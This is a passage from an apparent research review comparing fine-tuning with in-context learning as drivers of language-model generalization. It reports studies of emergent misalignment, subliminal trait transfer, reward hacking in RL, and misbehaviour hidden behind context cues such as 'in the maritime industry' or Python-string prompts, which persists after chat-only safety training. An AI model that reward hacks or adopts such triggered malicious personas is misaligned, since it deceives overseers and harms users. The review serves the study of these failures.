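Models can also give similar answers after different internal changes. Berczi and colleagues, discussing their work, said that prompted personas are largely role-play, since models often note that the user seems to want them to play a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by training a linear classifier on a model's activations to distinguish true from false statements. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

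Llama 3.3 70B could imitate historical figures after a system prompt, a list of facts in context or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. None of these methods changed much inside the model. After fine-tuning on the answers, false claims that the figures would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale, and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time when challenged. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time.

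The depth of the change therefore depended more on the training data than on whether the researchers used training at all. The classifier may partly detect how plausible or likely a statement is, but how often the models defended their claims supports the same conclusion. Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment only by fine-tuning, so they could not say whether the in-context version that Afonin and colleagues found is equally deep.

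None of these studies gave one model the same harmful examples both in context and through fine-tuning, then compared its answers question by question. Berczi and colleagues came close with GPT-4.1 and the Hitler facts, but they reported averages. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting in ten models. The prompts described a person, and one version also included 8 to 32 of the training examples. Fine-tuning and prompting generally shifted the models' choices in the same direction. However, the examples concerned a person's beliefs about themselves, and the descriptions in the prompts named some of the patterns the study measured.

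A question-by-question comparison would need more answers than most of these experiments collected. Afonin and colleagues sampled three answers per question after bad advice, so a question that draws misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time would show none about half the time. The comparison would also need a baseline, because both modes start from the same pretrained weights. On two larger sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.3 with the pretrained model's.

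### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any visible reference to cats, then take a student model with the same starting weights as the teacher and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the teacher's responses. The student then tends to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

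The formula for a single gradient step suggests why this can work. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change D in the weights. (The system prompt isn't literally a weight change, but it can act like one.) On an unrelated prompt x′, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by about D · ∇f(x′), so training the student to match it changes the student's weights by

Δθ = η (D · ∇f(x′)) ∇f(x′)

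The dot product of this step with D is η (D · ∇f(x′))², which is never negative. The step therefore never moves the student against D, the teacher's difference, whatever the prompt is about. Over many varied prompts, the student will usually acquire some of the teacher's other traits.

For number sequences, researchers have reported the effect from training but not from a prompt. This doesn't necessarily mean the two modes have different priors, since a prompt might contain too little evidence. A teacher model that loves cats gives number sequences slightly different probabilities than a model without that trait, so an ideal Bayesian could in principle detect the trait. If the cat-loving teacher were 1 per cent more likely to produce each sequence, 200 sequences in a prompt would multiply the odds by about 7, and 10,000 in training by about 10⁴³.

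The effect of training varies with the task and the system prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of training task, but its strength differed between them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect weakened or disappeared when the model was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment can spread this way too. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for every next token in reference solutions to mathematics problems. The student's average misalignment rate was 21.8 per cent, against 6.7 per cent for the original model. The teacher had not written the solutions, so the signal came entirely from its probabilities. This experiment has no in-context equivalent, because a prompt containing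 the same solutions would not include those probabilities.

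## Predicting the result of fine-tuning before it is done

If a model had the same inductive bias in context as in training, a developer could preview a fine-tuning run by putting some of the training examples in a prompt and asking the model questions on other subjects. The developer could then expect the fine-tuned model to answer in the same way. Comparing these previews with the fine-tuned model's answers is therefore a practical test of whether the two biases match. A reliable preview would also be useful because people are not good at forecasting what fine-tuning will do. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

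Researchers have also tried to predict the result from how the model answers the test questions before fine-tuning, with no examples in the prompt, and from how similarly the network represents the test questions and the training data.

### Forecasts across questions and across data sets

These predictors are hard to compare because studies test them on predicting different things. Suppose a model's answers to three questions get harm scores of 10, 20 and 30 after training on one data set, and 60, 70 and 80 after training on another. A predictor that forecasts 1, 2 and 3 for both data sets correlates perfectly with the scores in each, but its identical forecasts don't help a developer choose between the data sets.

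Pooling all six scores partly hides the problem, because the correlation is still 0.31. A forecast can therefore look moderately good over many combinations of data sets and questions while containing no information about the data sets. If in-context learning and fine-tuning had the same bias, the preview would change in the right way when the training examples changed.

### Training a model to forecast fine-tuning

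Qiu, Cloud and Roger, who consider in-context learning a poor approximation of SFT off-distribution, tried to improve the approximation by training. They call their method Meta-SFT, and one step of it works like this:

1. Choose a training domain and a test domain, such as career advice and finance.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on slightly evil career advice, then ask it a finance question, such as how much to invest. In their illustration, it recommends going all-in on the stock market. This answer becomes the target.
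3. Put random examples of the career advice in the original model's prompt and ask the same finance question. In the illustration, the model refuses to give unethical advice.
4. Change the original model's weights so that the target answer becomes more likely after that prompt.

They made 100 domains of advice and used 50 for this meta-training. Pairing each of the 50 as a training domain with each of the 50 as a test domain gives 2,500 combinations. This takes only 50 fine-tuning runs, because a model fine-tuned on one domain can answer questions from all 50. They tested the result on the remaining combinations, in which the training domain, the test domain or both were new.

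A judge model rated how evil the predicted answers and the fine-tuned models' real answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the ratings, which is roughly how many points a typical forecast is off by.

Two of the baselines address forecasts that ignore the data set, and both use real answers from fine-tuned models. One shuffles the answers among the training domains, so it reflects only the test domain, and the other shuffles them among the test domains, so it reflects only the training domain.

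After meta-training, Qwen-3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, had lower error than both shuffled baselines and ordinary in-context learning for all three kinds of new combination. Its lower error than both baselines suggests that the model used information about both the training and test domains.

The method failed for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which did worse than both baselines. Much of this was due to poor calibration, but even on correlation, which ignores calibration, the model did worse than the baseline that used only the test domain. That baseline was almost perfect. The choice of training data had hardly affected the small model's answers, so there was very little to predict. The failure was therefore due more to the small model than to the method.

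The researchers acknowledge a limitation of the success at 4 billion parameters. Every domain consisted of bad advice, and a few examples are enough to guess that training on bad advice in one domain leads to bad advice in another. The model may have learned little more than this and roughly how strong the effect is for each pair of domains.

### Surprising generalization

To make the task harder, Qiu, Cloud and Roger used domains of trivial beliefs and preferences, such as how one apologizes or how many books one reads in a year. Meta-training did fairly well on these domains with Qwen3-14B. But much of the generalization was again easy to guess. For example, wanting to be an artist generalized to handling stress with creative activities.

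Forecasts could still be far off, as one example shows. The training data used former German names for cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive, the fine-tuned model answered Poland and Germany, respectively. The original model, with the examples in its prompt, answered Ukraine and Russia. The meta-trained model predicted Belgium and Montenegro, which was wrong on both questions, though this was a demanding test because its meta-training had covered quite different kinds of domain.

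The researchers also wanted to test cases that people can't predict. They tried nine cases from Betley and colleagues' work on weird generalization, along with reversed relations, historical figures, broad personas and personality traits. They could not reproduce any surprising generalization in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they had none to forecast. They suspect that the models were too small. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding of a 0.67 correlation between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment.

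A much larger set of cases may now be available. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used automated search to find 6,575 data sets that look like ordinary training data but each cause one of eight unexpected behaviours (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). Many of these data sets cause the same behaviour across model families and sizes, so some might also do so in models small enough for meta-training.

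Ye and colleagues also found that frontier models predict these side effects better than people do. The comparison may overstate the models' advantage, because the search favoured data sets whose effects would surprise a human reader. Still, it suggests that a side effect should not be called unpredictable just because people fail to predict it.

Even if meta-training worked on such cases, it would not show that a model's in-context prior matches the inductive bias of gradient training. The method changes the model's weights until its in-context answers resemble those of fine-tuned models, and it is needed only because the original answers don't. The resulting model would be useful for forecasting, but its in-context behaviour would no longer be evidence of the original model's in-context prior.

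### Behaviour before fine-tuning

The simplest way to predict where a fine-tuned model will go wrong is to ignore the training data and look at where the model was already inclined to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the pretrained versions of their Qwen models, which had no safety training. The correlation between a question's harmlessness score in the pretrained model and its score after narrow fine-tuning was about 0.3, so pretrained behaviour accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between questions after fine-tuning.

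Individual questions show why the figure is so low. On a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 94 out of 100 for harmlessness after fine-tuning on insecure code, while the pretrained model scored only 68. On one version of a question about making a quick buck, the fine-tuned model scored 74 and the pretrained model 96. If fine-tuning had simply removed the safety training, the fine-tuned model should have scored lower on the question about the husband and higher on the one about money, as the pretrained model did.

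A pretrained model doesn't follow instructions well, so to get the pretrained scores, the researchers had to rewrite each question as text with the answer left blank. This change in format could also explain some of the mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues give a more general reason why a model's prior can't be the whole explanation. If it were, fine-tuning the same model on different narrow data sets would give each question nearly the same score every time, which is not what they found.

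A model's behaviour before fine-tuning may be more informative when the training teaches facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on some identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, led it to give correct identifiers for 5.8 per cent of the terms left out of training. This was much more likely for terms whose identifiers the model could already produce occasionally when sampled at a high temperature before fine-tuning. This makes sense because a model can hardly work out an arbitrary code from other codes, so fine-tuning could only bring out those that pretraining had already stored.

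### Distance inside the network

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted harmful answers from the model's internal representations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each training prompt, before any harmful fine-tuning, and averaged them to get a centre c. For a test prompt with activation a, the distance is

d = 1 − (a · c)/(|a| |c|)

which is 0 when a and c point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

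They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data set. The test prompts were 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average Spearman rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not just due to some prompts drawing harmful answers from any model.

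In a single gradient step, training on one input changes the output at another in proportion to the kernel between them. For a single linear layer, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the layer's two inputs, so prompts with similar activations should change together. The full model's kernel also depends on all the other layers, so distance between activations at one layer is at best a rough substitute for it.

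The figure of −0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because it does not describe single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the groups' average scores. Averaging removes much of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If that variation is independent between prompts and the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of size r between single prompts becomes

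r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

between groups of 20. With r = 0.23, this is about 0.73. A predictor that explains only 5 per cent of the variation between single prompts could therefore give the reported result. The trend would be real, but of limited use for deciding whether a particular prompt is safe.

There are other reasons for caution. The reported correlations come from the best layer for each model, although the trend appeared in many layers. For the three advice data sets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model, but this did not explain the result for insecure code. The correlation also changed sign for Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code when straight-line distance replaced the angle between activations, because straight-line distance mostly reflected the length of the activations.

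The distance measure hardly predicted the effects of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The average harm scores for different versions of the same question then varied over a range of 50 to 75 points, depending on the model. The correlations between distance and these differences were between −0.06 and −0.12.

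A direction fitted to the activations did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. But the researchers fitted it to harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can't use it before the fine-tuning run, though it can predict that model's answers to new prompts.

The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' regression. They took the activations for each question before narrow fine-tuning, projected them onto 150 random directions, and squared the results. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many of its coefficients to zero, to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. It explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation on questions left out of the fit. Zhang and colleagues report that its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower than that of predicting the average for every question.

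Within one fine-tuned model, then, internal representations predict results on single questions better than pretrained behaviour does, at least when there are scores to learn from. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each combination of fine-tuned model and question set, and covered only three combinations, all with Qwen models. A new training set would need new scores and a new regression.

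The experiments also gave evidence for why distance might matter. When a test prompt's activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts, fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in more similar ways. In a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, the first figure fell to 26 per cent. These results concern changes in activations, which are easier to predict than what the model will say.

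### Distance and the evil persona

Li and colleagues use their distance measure to argue against explaining emergent misalignment as the adoption of an evil persona. They reason that if fine-tuning simply switched the model to one, the result should resemble a model prompted to be evil. Using 2,000 unfiltered user requests, they compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models given either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight evil answers as examples. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code.

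| Model | After fine-tuning | Evil system prompt | Evil examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in every model. The average correlation for the system prompt was close to zero (−0.082) because large correlations in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. With Olmo, the system prompt produced nearly the same correlation as fine-tuning.

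The in-context examples are an even weaker comparison because they differed from the training data. They were evil answers to eight general questions, while the distances were measured from insecure code. If their effect also fades with distance, it should fade with distance from those eight questions. General requests are probably closer to those questions than programming requests, which could explain why harm increased with distance from code in three of the four models. A fair test would use the same examples in the prompt and in training, and measure distance from those examples in both cases.

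The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil everywhere. It counts much less against the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training changes the probabilities of many personas and the prompt changes them further. Fine-tuning could have made the model more likely to play a careless programmer without making it much more likely to play a malicious doctor. But an account this flexible could fit almost any pattern unless it also predicts which prompts will bring out which persona.

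Li and colleagues have better evidence that misalignment isn't a single thing inside the network. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo, the directions found after training on medical and on financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. So a theoretical model with one feature for general harmfulness, like the two-feature example in the previous section, can't describe both the medical and the code data.

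*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports the persona account, though it doesn't address these tests. It extracted directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had kept something that pretraining created. This doesn't show that a given data set will act through those directions.

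### Comparing predictors across training sets

Most of the correlations so far compare prompts within one fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues did vary the format of the training data, rewriting the same content as advice or as code. The code format produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. This fits their account, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code, but a handful of data sets isn't enough to estimate a correlation.

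In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison across training sets. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They raised each trait in a model and measured the change in the other 23, which they call spillover. They raised traits in up to four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in context, SFT on 50 examples, and RL that rewarded the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (pretrained only), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

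The table shows how well various predictors ranked the spillover from SFT.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same data in other models | 0.71 |
| Examples in context, base version of Qwen | 0.67 |
| System prompt, same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from SFT on other traits | 0.58 |
| RL for the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
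| SFT on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own spillover | 0.24 |
| Examples in context, instruction-tuned Qwen | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning a different model on the same data was the best predictor. In-context learning came close for the base version of Qwen but was the worst predictor in the table for the instruction-tuned version, the kind of model people deploy. How well in-context learning predicts the result of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained after pretraining.

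Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning undoes some of the earlier post-training. Whatever trait Hunter and colleagues trained, the instruction-tuned Qwen tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, care less about the user and claim more often to be sentient. The average shift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions. Eight examples in a prompt might not cause this shift, in which case the preview would miss a large part of what SFT does. The base version has no post-training to undo. Another possible reason is that the examples were less effective on the instruction-tuned version, where they failed to raise the intended trait in 6 of 24 cases, against 2 of 24 for the base version. The researchers excluded those cases, but weak effects in the remaining ones could still have lowered the correlation.

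The general shift also changes how to interpret the whole table. The fourth predictor estimates the effect of SFT on one trait by averaging its effects on the others. It contains almost no information about the data set, yet it reaches a correlation of 0.58. The correlations pool all pairs of traits, so a predictor can score well by capturing which traits move easily, whatever the training data. The in-context figure of 0.67 for base Qwen is therefore not much better than a forecast that ignores the examples. Subtracting each trait's average shift before computing the correlation would isolate the effect of the data.

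Models were poor at predicting their own spillover, and the weak correlation suggests why Qiu, Cloud and Roger thought a model would need training to do it. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better as an outside forecaster, and giving it theories of generalization, including the persona account, didn't clearly help.

Predictions based on human personality did about as well as Claude's other forecasts, but some of their failures were serious. SFT on cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas one would expect a more cooperative person to be more agreeable. The training answers may have contained cues about other traits, and each training run used only one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the models and how much from the data.

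Two other methods avoid a full training run. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes one that took 10 to 27 per cent of the GPU time of fine-tuning with adapters in the reported comparisons. On the Panda task, it predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show a hidden behaviour 23.2 per cent of the time, far below the 63.4 per cent measured after fine-tuning. Such a warning would still be useful, because searches for keywords and related meanings had detected no risk.

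*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's final performance from features of the data set and measurements from a short trial run. Over more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it predicted performance better than extrapolating from the early part of training. The method forecasts results across training runs, but only for performance, which is easier to define in advance than which unrelated traits will change. Because the trial run itself uses gradient training, the method's success is not evidence that prompts would work as well.

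None of these methods removes the need to know how a developer will train the model. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the spillover from RL resembled the spillover from RL on other models (0.63) more than that from SFT on the same model (0.42). They conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct", because training moves models along axes that partly resemble human personality. But the persona selection model does not explain why SFT and RL aimed at the same trait should have different side effects.

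## Which of the two governs behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Predictions about the effects of fine-tuning usually concern a model that answers a question with no other context. Deployed models also receive system prompts, documents, tool outputs and messages, and an agent on a long task has a record of its own actions in its context. The behaviour of these models depends on both training and context. Training affects behaviour only through the weights, which determine how the model responds to any later context. Context also affects training, because each gradient step depends on how the model responds to the prompts in its training examples.

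*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the contributions of training and context can't be separated. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of one fifth insecure code and four fifths ordinary helpful chat. On plain questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that system prompt. Taking away either the fine-tuning or the prompt removes nearly all of the misalignment, so there is no sensible way to divide the 22.3 per cent between them. One can still ask which is more useful for predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

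### Starting odds and evidence

Suppose training has suppressed a behaviour, and a prompt contains examples of it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, modelled how many examples it takes to bring the behaviour back. With one wanted and one unwanted behaviour, their law implies that after n examples of the unwanted one, its odds are

starting odds × (P₁/P₂)^(K·n)

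Here P₁ is the probability of such an example under the unwanted behaviour, P₂ is its probability under the wanted one, and K measures how much the model learns from each example.

Training could suppress the behaviour by lowering its starting odds, or by damaging the model's knowledge of the behaviour, which would bring P₁/P₂ closer to 1. The difference matters a great deal for safety. Suppose P₁/P₂ is 2 and K is 1. If the unwanted behaviour starts with a probability of 10 per cent, four examples are enough to make it the more likely of the two. If training cuts that probability to one in a million, 20 examples are enough. But if P₁/P₂ is 1, no number of examples will make the unwanted behaviour the more likely one.

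Arora and colleagues pretrained small transformers on synthetic documents from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. Modest amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the inferred prior but left the models' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they concluded that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn in context. This would explain why many-shot jailbreaking works. However, after fine-tuning, formulas without a prior fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as the formula with one, whose good fit is therefore weak evidence that the models combine a prior with evidence.

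### Three positions

On one view, training governs behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because it also determines how the model uses its context. Li and colleagues come close to this view. They reject persona explanations of emergent misalignment and call it a data-dependent form of generalization. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss partly by changing the model's general tendencies and partly by teaching it tendencies that appear only in certain contexts. Training produces both kinds of tendency, even though the second depends on the prompt to bring it out.

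There is some evidence that post-training affects behaviour in contexts very unlike its own. Post-training focuses on the assistant's replies, but in an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe in *The persona selection model*, it also changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message. The message promised the model a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads, and a harmful task it tends to avoid if the coin landed tails, then broke off before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, its pretrained version typically gave the two results about equal probability.

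A second view is that context governs behaviour, at least in long agent runs, where the model infers from its situation what kind of agent it is. Marks and colleagues describe a version of this view without endorsing it. A language model might simulate a whole story in which the assistant is one character, and the assistant might turn bad without having planned to, because similar stories often go that way. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being an assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, could move a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and its behaviour became less like an assistant's.

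An agent's own actions could strengthen such a drift. The formula for starting odds assumes that somebody else supplies the examples, but an agent's earlier steps stay in its context and serve as examples too. One careless step makes a careless agent a slightly better explanation of the record, which makes the next careless step more likely. One early random choice could therefore lead two runs with the same weights and task to behave very differently.

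Marks and colleagues hold a third view, that training and context both select among characters the model learned to simulate in pretraining. They argue that gradient descent tends to reuse existing mechanisms, and that simulating a character is one that can produce an assistant's behaviour. Lu's assistant direction fits this view, since the pretrained models already had it. But Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning is more than conditioning on evidence. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. If post-training can create new abilities, it might also create tendencies that no pretrained character had.

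On all three views, behaviour depends on both weights and context, so most observations fit all of them. A more informative experiment keeps the trained responses fixed and changes only the prompts. If the responses alone determined what the weights learn, the prompts wouldn't matter. On the persona view, the prompts should matter a lot, because writing insecure code on request is much weaker evidence of a malicious character than writing it unasked.

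### Changing the prompt used in training

This experiment is called inoculation prompting, and two groups published it at about the same time. In one test from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way also answers unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

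Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that cause emergent misalignment. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and from examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Training on harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment, and the prompt worked there too. Its effect in this case is a little surprising, since nothing in those answers is evil. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the answers with malice, and that the prompt accounts for this association.

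Their proposed mechanism is that a prompt which makes a behaviour less surprising leaves training with less to change. A model with two weights can illustrate this. Let its misbehaviour be

u + c × t

where u is a general tendency, c is a tendency linked to the training prompt, and t is 1 when the prompt is present and 0 when it is absent. Training raises misbehaviour to 1 with the prompt present, and gradient descent splits the remaining error equally between u and c. If the prompt has no effect beforehand, both weights go from 0 to 0.5, and the model still misbehaves at half strength without the prompt. If the prompt alone already produces misbehaviour of 0.9, only 0.1 is left to learn, and u rises to just 0.05.

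This predicts that the prompts that elicit a behaviour most strongly before training will also prevent it best. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited a behaviour and how well it prevented it was 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy on mathematics problems, 0.69 for toxic replies on a discussion forum and 0.90 for a misleading feature in restaurant reviews.

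The restaurant reviews resemble the ambiguous data used to measure inductive bias. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to rate reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambience was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 2 or less. The test set reversed this relation, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. When the training prompt stated that reviews mentioning ambience had higher ratings, the trained model relied on ambience much less. The best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambience did much worse.

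The feature that the weights come to rely on depends on the prompt as well as the labelled examples. The more strongly a prompt produces a behaviour in context, the less the trained model shows that behaviour without the prompt. In-context behaviour is therefore inversely linked to the result of gradient training, rather than a preview of it.

The mechanism does not explain every result. In the reward hacking experiments, none of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 hack before training, yet they prevented hacking far better than unrelated instructions did. The prompts may have raised the probability of a hack, for example from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which a small sample would miss. Training would then still need to change the model less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the bad advice or broad misalignment they target,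 perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

Small changes in wording can matter too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly mentioning Spanish, which suggests that inoculation can draw on associations from earlier training. "You are Alice" worked less well than explicitly mentioning capitals, for unknown reasons.

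### Reward hacking in production training

Both inoculation studies used SFT, whereas developers train agents largely with RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid's team trained models in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training and also fine-tuned them on synthetic documents. The models learned to reward hack and became broadly misaligned.

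Dubiński and colleagues summarize how safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, while up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. That figure is a share of the earlier effect, not the rate of misaligned actions. A developer who had tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

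The training prompt also made a large difference. When it presented reward hacking as acceptable, emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the tests did not include that prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn in pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment, and that the prompt interrupts this association. This is close to the persona view. In RL, the prompt can also affect the data, because the model produces its own attempts while reading it. (With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of RL reweights what that model already does on the training prompts, so a different prompt gives RL a different starting point.)

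MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to allow hacking, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning. This worked less well than using prompts that allowed hacking from the start. The model was still misaligned, especially when it acted as an agent.

Later attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the question at the UK AI Security Institute. A reader of their post pointed out that the prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding. The reader also noted that most rates were low and the error bars fairly wide. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned context-dependent hacking strategies and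 sometimes found new ones in new environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned.

One possible reason is that training with RL alone leaves out the synthetic documents. If those documents strengthen the link between hacking and other bad behaviour, a model trained without them may be less likely to generalize from one to the other. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation would need a direct test.

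### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

A model that passes ordinary tests after a remedy such as inoculation may still misbehave when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by asking each model similar questions with and without a cue from the training data. The fish recipes in the table contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes in that data set were safe.

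| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Question mentions fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
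| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Request for teaching material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result is the easiest to interpret. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". The misaligned answers were not recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes and had linked it to the sea.

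The two-weight model also shows why adding safe data can have this effect. Let t now be 1 when the cue is present. The harmful examples require u + c to be 1, and the safe examples, which lack the cue, require u to be 0, so c must be 1. The safe data remove the general tendency, so the tendency linked to the cue must account for all of the harmful behaviour. The penalty that kept harmful medical advice narrow in Soligo's experiments works in a similar way, except that the safe examples here do not cover every context in which the broad behaviour might appear.

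More safe training after the harmful training helped, leaving a rate of only 0.41 per cent even with the cue. The effect also varied between models. When trained on insecure code for teaching, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 0.3 per cent of the time with the cue, compared with 7.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. These remedies still reduce risk, but ordinary tests can overstate by how much.

Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behaviour they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler's life with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models and left out one in which inoculation failed. Without a system prompt, most of the remaining models never or almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models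 said so nearly 100 per cent of the time. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some said so in up to 90 per cent of answers and others in none. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could lead models to say they were Hitler.

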